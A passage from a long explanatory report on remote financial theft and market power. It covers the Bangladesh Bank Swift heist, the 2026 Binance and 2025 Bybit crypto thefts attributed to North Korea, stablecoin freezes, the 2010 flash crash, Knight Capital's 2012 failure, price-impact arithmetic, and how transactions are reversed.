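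The criminal case in Bangladesh has moved even more slowly. Investigators suspected from the start that someone inside the country had helped. In June 2026, Khan reported on the Bangladeshi news site Arthosuchak that police were preparing to act against ten Bangladeshi people and institutions named in a draft charge sheet. Police had not filed the charge sheet by 25 November, when a Dhaka court postponed the deadline for the investigation report for the hundredth time, to 30 December (bdnews24.com, 2026). No court has established whether any of them were involved.

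More than ten years after the theft, about 82% of the money that reached Manila, or $66 million, is still missing. The theft succeeded in the sense that most of this money was not recovered, although nobody has shown publicly how much of it reached North Korea. The launderers presumably kept a share, and gamblers may have lost some of it.

### Whether the route has narrowed

Swift said that the intruders had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers, not its own network. But a message from a badly protected bank carries the same authentication as one from a well-protected bank. A Bangladeshi police investigator said that Bangladesh Bank had no firewall and had connected its Swift computers through second-hand switches costing about $10.

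In 2016 Swift started its Customer Security Programme, a set of rules for the computers that banks use to connect to the network. The rules require banks to separate these machines from the rest of their systems, demand more than a password at login and monitor for unusual activity. The first version had 16 mandatory controls, and by 2024 there were 25. Each bank has to declare every year whether it complies. Other banks can ask to see the declaration before they decide whether to trust its messages, and Swift can report banks that don't comply to their supervisors. Since 2021 banks have also needed an independent assessment, because many had previously assessed themselves.

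Swift also began offering banks daily reports of their message traffic, which they can compare with their own records even if an intruder has altered those records. The New York Fed set up a telephone line that account holders can call at any hour. In 2017 the Philippines brought casinos under its anti-money-laundering law. These changes address most of the weak points in the 2016 case, including the unanswered calls over the weekend.

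The same method has produced smaller gains since then. In 2017 thieves tried to take about $60 million from Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan, which recovered nearly all of it. An indictment that the US Department of Justice unsealed in 2021 lists several later targets, including Bancomext, a Mexican state bank, and a bank in Malta. Thieves tried to take about $110 million from Bancomext and failed. In 2019 they sent about €13 million out of the Maltese bank, which the press identified as Bank of Valletta. The bank closed its systems for a day and recovered much of the money. Banco de Chile lost about $10 million in 2018. Shields also mentions banks that discovered the intruders before any money left, and others that got fraudulent payments reversed.

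Stealing through Swift seems to have become harder, at least for very large sums. The evidence is weaker than the list suggests, because banks have good reasons to keep quiet about thefts and Bangladesh Bank may always have been an exception. Some thefts before the new rules were also small or unsuccessful.

Thieves exploited the same weakness in Brazil in July 2025. They used the access of C&M Software, which connects smaller financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems, to take money from accounts its clients held at the central bank. One client alone lost 541 million reais, about $100 million. Police said an employee had sold the thieves login details for around 15,000 reais, and they froze an account holding 270 million reais. The orders went through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, which runs day and night, so the thieves did not have to wait for a holiday weekend.

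North Korean groups may have lost interest in Swift partly because stealing cryptocurrency was easier. Getting money out of a bank still required people like those in Manila, and such people get caught. In 2021 the US Department of Justice announced a plea agreement with a dual American and Canadian citizen who had organised the laundering of millions of dollars for the hackers. Cryptocurrency thefts need far fewer helpers at the moment of theft, and the sums have become much larger, such as the $6.3 billion reported in *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026).

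## The Binance theft of October 2026

A private key is a very large secret number, and anyone who knows the key to a bitcoin address can spend the bitcoin held there. The owner's software uses the key to sign a transfer. Computers around the world check the signature and, if it is valid, add the transfer to a shared ledger. No bank reviews the order, and after about an hour nobody can realistically reverse it. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank had to get their orders past the New York Fed and then needed accounts and helpers in Manila. A thief with a private key needs almost none of that, at least at the moment of the theft. Having the key is almost the same as having the money, though the law still treats the coins as stolen. Cryptocurrency is therefore about the clearest test of how much money someone can take by sending messages.

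Many cryptocurrency owners leave the keys to their coins with an exchange, a company that trades and stores coins for customers. A customer's balance is a claim on the company, much like a bank deposit. Exchanges typically keep most of their coins in cold wallets, whose keys stay on devices without an internet connection. They keep coins for withdrawals in hot wallets, whose keys are on connected computers so that software can pay out automatically at any hour. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the hot wallets of Binance, the world's largest exchange.

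### Twenty minutes in October

Binance first said that hackers had got in through one engineer's laptop, as *Binance halts trading after biggest-ever crypto hack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that night. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises the fuller account that the company published on 3 November. On 20 October, the intruders used an employee's compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tool to reach two engineers who worked on the wallet systems. On 29 October, they obtained a permission that let them into the system that signs withdrawals. They bypassed Binance's procedures for approving large outflows, according to *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026). Their software then deleted itself and its logs, which slowed the investigation.

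The transfers began at 8:05 p.m. UTC (4:05 p.m. in New York). According to *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026), five hot wallets sent out 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes. Wallets on two other blockchains followed a minute later. At 8:20 the thieves took 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (TRM Labs, 2026) counts ten affected blockchains, and *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that most of the theft happened within about 20 minutes. By comparison, the Bangladesh Bank thieves needed 95 minutes just to send their orders.

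Estimates of the amount stolen vary because firms price the coins differently. Binance puts it at $6.34 billion, and the cryptocurrency-tracing companies TRM Labs and Elliptic estimate $6.36 billion and $6.43 billion, respectively.

TRM attributed the theft to TraderTraitor with "high confidence" within a day. The security researcher samczsun, in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, places this hacking group under the RGB, North Korea's military intelligence agency. The FBI and the US Secret Service named the same group that weekend (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). TRM relied partly on resemblances to earlier thefts, such as funding the operation with small withdrawals from a service that hides where coins come from, and obtaining signatures in advance and then using them all at once. North Korea has long denied such accusations, and no court has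 tested this one.

TRM dated the preparations to about 36 hours before the theft, when the thieves' wallets became active. Binance reported that the intruders were in its systems at least nine days earlier. A blockchain publicly records transfers, but not the break-in that made them possible.

### Freezing the stablecoins

About 40% of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. A company issues them and holds reserves to back them. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. The program that runs each token includes a list of blocked addresses, and the issuer can add to the list at any time. The program rejects any transfer of that token from a blocked address, even if the thief still has the key.

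The token issuers Tether and Circle had to act quickly because the thieves were already swapping the stolen tokens for coins that nobody could freeze. Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security group SEAL, suspected a hack and contacted Tether at 4:38 p.m. New York time, according to Chowdhary. Tether and Circle began freezing tokens less than half an hour later. Binance first publicly acknowledged a "potential security issue" at 5:15. By 5:25 the two issuers had announced freezes totaling more than $2.3 billion. The public ledger helped the victim because an outsider could see the coins leaving and contact the right company, whereas in the Bangladesh case only the banks could see the payments.

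People did nearly all of the issuers' work. Someone noticed and phoned or wrote to someone else, who decided to block an address on suspicion. The theft took place when it was a weekday afternoon in New York and these people were awake. The thieves may have cared more about catching Binance at a bad moment, or they may have moved as soon as they had the permission.

By late November, frozen or seized assets had reached $2.85 billion, about 45% of the loss Binance reported. Tether had frozen more than $1.5 billion and Circle about $1.1 billion, and smaller issuers and other companies accounted for most of the rest.

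### Moving coins without the thief's key

A small part of the $2.85 billion came from a more unusual intervention involving Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether. Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token govern it by voting in a body called ArbitrumDAO, but a twelve-member Security Council can act in an emergency if nine members agree. The council can change the software that connects Arbitrum to Ethereum.

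On 30 October the Arbitrum Security Council briefly replaced part of Arbitrum's software with a version that could issue a transfer from the thief's address without the thief's signature. It moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together worth about $31 million, and restored the original software in the same transaction, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The coins are now at an address from which only a vote of ArbitrumDAO can release them. The council had used this method once before, to move 30,765 ether from another thief, according to its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

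On Arbitrum, nine council members acting together can override a private key's control of its coins. The council used this power against thieves, but it would also work against anyone else, and an attacker who captured nine members' keys could presumably use it too.

### The ether and bitcoin

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, and their main networks have no council of this kind. Undoing the theft on either network would require most of its users to adopt new rules. Ethereum's users did this once, in 2016, but declined to do it after a later theft. The FBI observed the thieves converting the stolen assets mainly into ether.

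Elliptic's figures for 20 November, which Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports, give the best overall account of the money:

| Where the money was on 20 November 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion |
| At addresses linked to the theft, mostly in ether and bitcoin | $2.35 billion |
| Bitcoin passed through mixing | $0.15 billion |
| Remainder of Elliptic's $6.43 billion total | about $1.1 billion |

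Falling prices probably explain some of the remainder. Bitcoin and ether lost a good part of their value in November, so the coins the thieves still held were worth less than when they were stolen. Fees, losses on hurried swaps and coins the tracers lost track of presumably account for the rest.

Three weeks after the theft, the thieves had barely touched the bitcoin they took directly from Binance, and all 18,270 coins sat at 19 addresses. The coins were worth $1.4 billion at the price of about $77,000 in the first days after the theft, and about $1.07 billion at the price of $58,410 shown on CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026). The thieves had lost more than $300 million on paper by waiting, several times the proceeds of the Bangladesh theft.

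The thieves moved the ether faster, emptying five of their nine largest ether wallets, which held 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, between 17 and 20 November. They sent most of it to new addresses and swapped some for bitcoin through THORChain, a network that exchanges coins between blockchains without a company in the middle. They then put bitcoin through coinjoins, transactions that combine payments from many people so that an observer can't easily match senders to recipients.

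iFynx's *Where Is the $6.3B Stolen From Binance?* (2026) put the running totals on 28 November at more than $600 million through THORChain and $342 million through coinjoins. These figures overlap, since the same money can go through both. Almost all of the coinjoins went through a coordinator called Kruw, who organises the transactions but never holds the coins. Reiner (2026), in *Binance hack*, reports that Kruw refused to block the stolen funds. The mixed total had grown by about $24 million a day since 20 November. At that pace the thieves would need roughly three more months to mix everything they still held, with tracing firms following the coins the whole time.

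To spend mixed bitcoin, the thieves still need someone to buy it for dollars or yuan, or accept it for goods. Elliptic had found few signs of such conversions by 20 November. At this step a thief is most likely to need people again, usually brokers who ask few questions. It resembles the casino stage in Manila, except that the thieves can put it off for years.

### What Binance has got back

By late November, Binance had recovered very little of the stolen money and had not publicly confirmed any amount. The independent investigator SomaXBT counted about $32 million, or 0.5% of the total, as recovered, but this was the Arbitrum money, which Binance did not have.

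The largest recovery under way was an American lawsuit. On 23 November prosecutors asked a federal court in Washington to order the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion of frozen USDC, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). If the court agrees, the tokens will belong to the United States, which would then have to decide how to pass them on. *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) notes that, according to the complaint, Circle can block the tokens but cannot transfer them out of the thieves' addresses. Circle has agreed to issue new USDC to the government instead, which it can do because a USDC token is a claim on Circle, and Circle still has the dollars. The thieves would be left with old tokens that nobody could spend.

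Binance also obtained a freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi on 18 November. The order covers about 26,000 addresses, with the option to add more, and allows Binance to serve notice by sending messages to them on the blockchain. The court had set a hearing for 1 December on whether to continue the order. It cannot stop a bitcoin transfer, but it can cause legal trouble for an exchange or broker that later accepts the coins, if that firm respects Abu Dhabi's courts or does business in countries that do.

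Customers lost little beyond a period without withdrawals. Binance said it had replaced all of the missing assets by 13 November, using its own money and two insurance funds. Sabin quotes a trader who thought the same loss would have been "catastrophic" for any other crypto company. Financially, the theft was mostly a transfer from Binance's owners and reserves to North Korea. The thieves never had any influence over how the exchange was run.

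### Bybit, where people did sign

The previous record was the theft of about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet, which is supposed to be much harder to rob, and several authorised people had to approve each transfer on separate devices.

The thieves left that requirement in place and changed what the approvers saw. They had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose web page Bybit's staff used to prepare and sign transfers. The page showed a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but the data the staff signed gave the thieves control of the cold wallet. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, later said that the web address and destination had looked right, but that the signing device had not shown the full details in a readable form. The signatures were all genuine, so the Ethereum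 network accepted the transaction. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) also traces the loss to the compromised signing page.

Human sign-off therefore helps only if the signer can see what the order will do without relying on the system that prepared it. The bank employee who queried the misspelt "Foundation" in 2016 was reading the payment order itself, whereas Bybit's signers were reading a description that the thieves had written. More signers would not have helped, because they would all have read the same description.

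Bybit recovered even less than Binance is likely to. Nearly all of the stolen funds were ether or close equivalents, so issuers could freeze little of them, and two months later Zhou put the frozen share at under 4%. The difference from Binance's 45% comes mainly from which assets were in the wallets. It probably doesn't show that the industry has become ten times better at stopping thieves, although issuers did react quickly in October.

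### The totals, and North Korea's share

Chainalysis, another tracing firm, counted about $2.2 billion in crypto thefts in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. The early 2026 figures come from TRM.

| Period | All crypto thefts | Attributed to North Korea | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.2 billion | $1.3 billion | 61% |
| 2025 | $3.4 billion | $2.0 billion | 59% |
| January to April 2026 | about $0.76 billion | $0.58 billion | 76% |
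| Binance, 29 October 2026 | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion | |

Other thefts between May and December would add to the total for 2026. The attributions are also uncertain. TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* attributes only about $800 million in thefts to North Korea for 2024, because TRM leaves out attacks that it attributes with low confidence. A group of UN member states monitoring sanctions on North Korea put the country's thefts at $2.84 billion for the 21 months to September 2025, according to The Daily Hodl's *North Korea Steals $2,837,000,000 in Bitcoin and Crypto in 21 Months* (2025).

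A few very large thefts make up most of these sums. Two attacks in April accounted for all of the $577 million stolen in early 2026 (The Block, *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses*, 2026). By then TRM's total for North Korean thefts since 2017 had passed $6 billion, so the Binance theft took about as much in one evening as the country's hackers had taken in the previous nine years.

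The theft was still small compared with the financial system. The thieves took about 0.25% of the value of the whole crypto market, which was $2.56 trillion on 2 November. Fedwire moves $6.3 billion in about two minutes on an average day.

The stolen sum was about a fifth of North Korea's national income in 2024, and the part nobody has frozen was about a tenth. North Korea publishes almost no statistics, so these fractions rely on an estimate by South Korea's central bank, which put that income at 44 trillion won, roughly $32 billion. Foreign trade is a better comparison, because North Korea needs foreign currency for imports and has few legal ways to earn it under sanctions. Its trade with China, by far its largest official partner, came to around $2.2 billion in 2024, and most of that was imports.

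### What the money has bought

A UN panel of experts reported in 2024 that, according to one member state, cyber theft brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency and paid for 40% of its work on weapons of mass destruction. Nobody outside the country can check those percentages, and the member state probably relied on intelligence it could not publish. The member states' monitoring group later reported that North Korea also used stablecoins directly to buy and sell military equipment and raw materials such as copper.

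The stolen money has probably let North Korea build missiles faster and endure sanctions for longer, but it did not create the weapons programme. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, before bitcoin existed, and had tested intercontinental missiles by 2017, when the crypto thefts were only beginning. Since 2023 it has also earned large sums by sending Russia shells and soldiers, so its recent progress is hard to credit to the hackers. Other governments take North Korea seriously because of its army of more than a million people and its roughly 50 nuclear warheads. Stolen cryptocurrency can pay for some of the parts, but North Korea needs factories, engineers and soldiers to turn them into power over other countries.

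The thieves also depend on the state, whose territory helps them keep what they steal. Ilya Lichtenstein stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 and still had most of it in 2022, when American agents arrested him in New York and seized 94,000 coins. For five and a half years nobody else could take the bitcoin, until investigators found a copy of the key in an online storage account. The members of TraderTraitor work for a government that will not extradite them, and if they are careful with their keys, they can leave 18,270 bitcoin untouched for as long as they like.

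## Electronic trading, the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading might seem a better route to lasting power than thefts like the one from Binance, because anyone with an account and a willing broker can lawfully order trades worth billions of dollars remotely. The two best-documented cases are accidents. In 2010 an automated sale of index futures helped set off a fall of more than 5% in American share prices within minutes. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes.

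### How much of trading is automated

Trading is electronic when a computer carries the order to the market, even if a person chose every detail. It is algorithmic when software also sets the timing and size of each purchase or sale, and autonomous when software chooses what to hold. A pension fund manager who presses a button to buy 1,000 Apple shares is trading electronically. If the manager gives a program an order for two million shares and the program splits it into smaller trades over the afternoon, the trading is algorithmic. If the fund's software chose to buy Apple and can sell the shares without anyone's approval, the trading is autonomous.

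The best statistics on electronic trading are for currencies. Currency turnover averaged $9.5 trillion a day in April 2025 (BIS, 2025). The electronic share was 59%, or about $5.6 trillion a day, almost the same as in the 2022 survey, according to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). Traders still arrange many of the larger deals by voice, partly because this moves the price less. Lambert (2025), in *A More Electronic FX Market?*, notes that the BIS did not publish detailed percentages for each way of trading.

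The BIS describes bond markets as less electronic than currency markets but gives no figure for bonds. In recent years, the research firm Coalition Greenwich has estimated that roughly 60% of trading in Treasuries, the US government's bonds, is electronic, as is somewhat under half of trading in the safer corporate bonds. By these rough estimates, Treasuries are about as electronic as currencies.

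Almost all orders for US shares now travel electronically. O'Connor (2025), of the broker Liquidnet, reports in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* that an average of 17.1 billion shares changed hands each day in the first eight months of 2025. About 45% of that volume came from market makers, which continuously offer to buy and to sell, and high-frequency traders, whose software trades very fast and often holds a position for seconds. The 45% figure is the nearest thing to a measure of autonomous trading, since software at these firms picks the positions as well as the timing, though people write the software and set its limits. It leaves out slower funds run by software, and it understates algorithmic trading because most large investors use programs to split up their orders.

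Much higher figures are common, such as the widely repeated claim that high-frequency traders accounted for 73% of US share trading in 2009. Skinner (2010), a blogger on banking, traced that figure to the consultancy Aite Group by way of Wikipedia, and complained that people were confusing high-frequency with algorithmic trading. Reuters put the high-frequency share at about 60% at the time. High-frequency trading has no precise legal or regulatory definition (Congressional Research Service, *High-Frequency Trading*, 2014), so two firms can count the same trades differently. Claims that algorithms do 80% of all trading usually come without a source, and there seems to be no reliable figure for autonomous trading in any of the four markets.

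### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 in May 2010. Buyers and sellers exchange only money, and they trade the contracts on a fully electronic market run by the CME, a Chicago exchange company.

The main official account is a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was already down about 2.5% for the day when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. People at the company decided to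 sell, and a program did the selling, under instructions to trade at 9% of the previous minute's volume regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts but rarely hold large positions for long, so they soon began selling them, mostly to one another. This raised the trading volume, and because the program set its pace by volume, it sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other firms, which profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

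By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. The CME's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop. The main share indices were already down more than 4% on the day by about 2:40. They fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly.

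Some individual shares fared much worse, partly because many small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped below a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a cent a share. The exchanges cancelled these trades. Five days later, the SEC chairman told Congress that the cancellations covered 286 securities. The joint report later counted more than 300 securities with such trades.

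The CME disputed the emphasis on the fund's order. In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and that the mood had been bad well before. Both points are true, but they matter less if the usual buyers can absorb very little. Kirilenko and colleagues found that market makers and high-frequency traders never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts in the four days they studied. High-frequency traders also followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the days before, so a crash could apparently happen without any of their programs malfunctioning.

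One person, Navinder Sarao, faced charges over that day. He traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London and used software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made the market seem to have more sellers than it did. The CFTC said he made about $879,000 on 6 May. Economists disagree about whether his orders contributed much to the crash. Sarao had been doing this for years before British police arrested him in 2015. He pleaded guilty, agreed to give up about $12.9 million, and was sentenced to one year of home confinement.

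### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the router failed.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On that server, the switch still started Power Peg. Power Peg also no longer stopped when an order was filled, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares.

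When the market opened, 212 ordinary customer orders reached the faulty server, which sent a continuous stream of smaller orders for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. It was left owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

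Staff had several chances to stop it. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen and left the technicians to look for the fault while the router was still running. The technicians then removed the new code from the seven working servers, and this started Power Peg on those too.

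Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the combined value of the unwanted positions. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, so the firm bore nearly all of the loss. It survived that week because a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company, and it merged with a competitor, GETCO, the next year. It paid a $12 million penalty to the SEC (2013).

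An intruder in control of the router that morning could have done all of this on purpose, moving dozens of prices and probably bankrupting Knight, but the shares would have belonged to Knight. To profit, the intruder would have needed an account elsewhere, owned by some person or company, to take the other side of the trades. A broker or court could have frozen that account, much as a bank in Manila could have frozen the accounts of the Bangladesh Bank thieves.

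Someone who controlled every firm behind the 45% of share volume would have much more power, mostly to cause disorder by selling heavily or refusing to trade. The flash crash suggests that prices could then fall very quickly, but that other investors would start buying once shares looked cheap.

### How far an order moves the price

Traders have a rule of thumb for how much a large order moves a price:

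price impact ≈ Y · σ · √(Q/V)

The price impact is the average percentage change in price between the first and last trades of the order. Q is the total size of the order, which may be split into thousands of small trades, and V is the number of shares normally traded in a day. σ (sigma) is the stock's volatility, roughly the percentage by which its price moves on a typical day. Y is a constant, usually near 1.

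With Y = 1 and σ = 2%, an order for a tenth of a day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%. An order for a full day's volume moves it by 2%. An order must be four times as large to move the price twice as far.

| Order as a share of daily volume | Impact if Y = 1 | Impact if Y = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.44% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The last column uses Vasaikar's (2026) estimate for Apple shares, from *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*. Vasaikar had to guess from anonymous records which small trades belonged to the same large order, and correcting for bias halved the estimate to 0.34, so Y = 1 is probably high for Apple.

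The square root itself has much better support. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the entire Tokyo Stock Exchange, lists earlier measurements from many markets, and their exponents cluster around one half. The rule also holds for bitcoin, according to the review *Market Impact* (2022). A common explanation is that few people want to trade close to the current price and more are willing to trade further away from it. If the number of shares on offer at each price grows in proportion to its distance from the current price, the total a buyer must purchase to move the price grows with the square of the move, so the impact grows with the square root of the order. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) develops a theory along these lines.

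The review *Order flow and price formation* (2021) explains that very small orders depart from the rule, with an impact closer to proportional to their size. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the rule describes orders that are small compared with trading volume and executed neither very fast nor very slowly, so the 2% figure for a full day's volume is an extrapolation. The flash crash was far outside the range where the rule applies. If σ was 2%, an order for 1.3% of the day's volume should have moved the E-mini by about 0.23%, but the actual fall was more than twenty times as large.

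### Why pushing a price up earns nothing by itself

Someone who buys a lot of shares raises their price, and it is tempting to think they could then sell at a profit. But selling pushes the price down again. Suppose investors normally trade $500 million of a company's shares a day, σ is 2%, and a manipulator buys $50 million worth. By the last purchase the price is 0.63% higher. The earlier purchases were cheaper, and the manipulator pays on average about 0.42% more than the starting price. (The average height of a square-root curve is two thirds of its final height.)

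The manipulator now sells everything. The sales start at 0.63% above the original price, end at about the original price and average 0.21% above it. The manipulator loses 0.21% of $50 million, or about $105,000, on the round trip before fees. If the price drifts back to its original level before the selling starts, the loss is four times as large.

Prices tend to drift back after a trade moves them. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), another study of Tokyo data, found that the impact of each small trade fades in inverse proportion to the square root of the time since the trade. The study also combined trades by unrelated traders into artificial large orders, which had the same impact as real ones. This suggests that trading moves prices mechanically, whether or not the trader knows anything about the company. A remote actor could therefore move a price without inside knowledge, but the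 effect would mostly wear off.

Criminals can profit by using other people's money to raise a share's price. Japan's financial regulator counted more than ¥500 billion (about $3.5 billion) of trades that criminals made through hijacked brokerage accounts in the first five months of 2025. Typically, they already owned little-traded shares, used the victims' money to buy more and raise the price, then sold their own. The total includes both purchases and sales, so the criminals' profit was much smaller.

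A trader who has bet on a fall can also profit if other people have to sell. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when the price drops, and the trader can buy from them cheaply. This requires enough forced sellers, and the trader must buy before bargain hunters arrive, which took only minutes in 2010.

A manipulator could make more money with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose the manipulator in the example also holds derivatives that gain as much as $1 billion of the shares would. The 0.63% rise is then worth $6.3 million, if the manipulator can cash in the derivatives at that price, while moving the price costs a few hundred thousand dollars. But the sellers of those derivatives often protect themselves by buying the shares, which raises the price too early.

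Regulators can also see who gained. In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused the American trading firm Jane Street of moving an index of bank shares while holding much larger options positions on it. The regulator impounded ₹48.4 billion (about $570 million) of alleged gains. Jane Street denied manipulation and appealed. An exchange may also cancel trades, as the London Metal Exchange did with a morning of nickel trading in 2022.

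### Limits on large positions

A trader needs a broker to reach an American exchange. Under a rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, brokers must limit what each customer can order. They must set credit and capital limits in advance and have controls that block orders exceeding them. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule, so the rule did not guarantee working controls. American customers must usually put up at least half the price of shares they buy with borrowed money. If the price falls, the broker can demand more money or sell the shares.

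Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee that each gets what the other owes. They collect deposits from brokers to cover possible losses. In January 2021 small investors were buying huge numbers of shares in the video game retailer GameStop, many of them through the app Robinhood. Early on 28 January the clearing house asked Robinhood for about $3 billion more. Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop that morning, and the price collapsed. The clearing house later reduced its demand. A call for deposits can quickly stop millions of people from trading.

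Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares has to disclose it, within five business days if they want to influence the company. Large purchases may also require a filing with the competition authorities and a waiting period before the deal can go through.

These limits leave gaps. Archegos, a private investment firm in New York, built up positions of about $160 billion in a few companies by early 2021, mostly through derivatives with several banks. It did not legally own most of the shares, so it did not have to disclose them, and each bank saw only its own part. Its buying helped push the prices up for months. When some of the prices fell in March, the banks demanded more money, and Archegos could not pay and lost its positions within days. The banks lost more than $10 billion, and a jury convicted the founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in 2024.

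Regulators have had a similar problem with Treasuries. After a takeover in 2018, the CME could see most trading in both Treasuries and Treasury futures, but no regulator could, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. A trader who spread a position across both markets would have been harder to notice. Limits of this kind therefore work better against a large position in one place than against one spread across many firms or markets.

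### What shares give their owner

Shareholders vote, mostly to elect directors and approve mergers, but they cannot give orders to a company's staff. The directors appoint the chief executive, who gives the orders. If the parties disagree about who is entitled to what, a court decides. An index futures contract, such as the E-mini, carries no votes.

Buying a meaningful number of votes takes time. Suppose investors trade 0.5% of a company's shares each day and a buyer wants a tenth of the company. If the buyer takes 10% of each day's volume, the purchase takes 200 trading days, or more than nine months, and the buyer has to disclose the stake about halfway through. With σ at 2%, the square-root rule implies a price about 9% higher by the end, even before other investors react to the disclosure.

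Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter went through all of these steps. By April 2022 Musk had bought about 9% of the company, which did not give him control of it. He turned down a seat on the board and offered to buy the whole company. The directors then adopted a plan that would have diluted his stake if he passed 15%, by letting other shareholders buy new shares cheaply. Soon afterwards they agreed to sell for $44 billion. When Musk tried to withdraw, Twitter sued in Delaware, and the sale went through in October, a day before the judge's deadline. Musk dismissed the chief executive that night, which he could not have done with a 9% stake.

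Control of a company can depend more on votes than on money. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board by persuading much larger shareholders to vote for its candidates. Shareholders can vote online, and much of the persuading can happen remotely. At some companies, an investor could not gain control even by buying every share on the stock market. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg owns shares that carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes.

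## How transactions are undone

A gain made through a network lasts only if nobody undoes the transaction. Exchanges cancelled trades after the flash crash, and stablecoin issuers froze part of the money stolen from Binance. Blockchain users, exchanges, banks and courts can all take gains back, but they differ in who can order a reversal, how long they have to act and who bears the loss.

### The DAO and Ethereum's hard fork

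The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Investors paid in ether, received tokens and were supposed to vote on which projects to support. The fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016.

On 17 June somebody exploited a mistake in the program. Investors could leave by moving their share into a new, smaller fund, but the program paid out the share before it updated its record of what it owed them. The thief's software repeated the request many times within one transaction and collected each time. WithSecure (2016), a security company, put the loss at 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $53 million, or about a third of the fund.

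The thief could not spend the ether immediately. Under The DAO's rules, money in a new fund had to stay there for about 27 days while other investors decided whether to join, as Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). Although the rule was not meant to prevent theft, it gave Ethereum's users time to respond.

The developers first tried a mild remedy. Miners, whose computers then added transactions to the ledger, would reject any transfer out of The DAO or its offshoots. On 28 June, *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) reported that the new code would let attackers make miners run computations nobody had paid for, and the developers dropped the plan.

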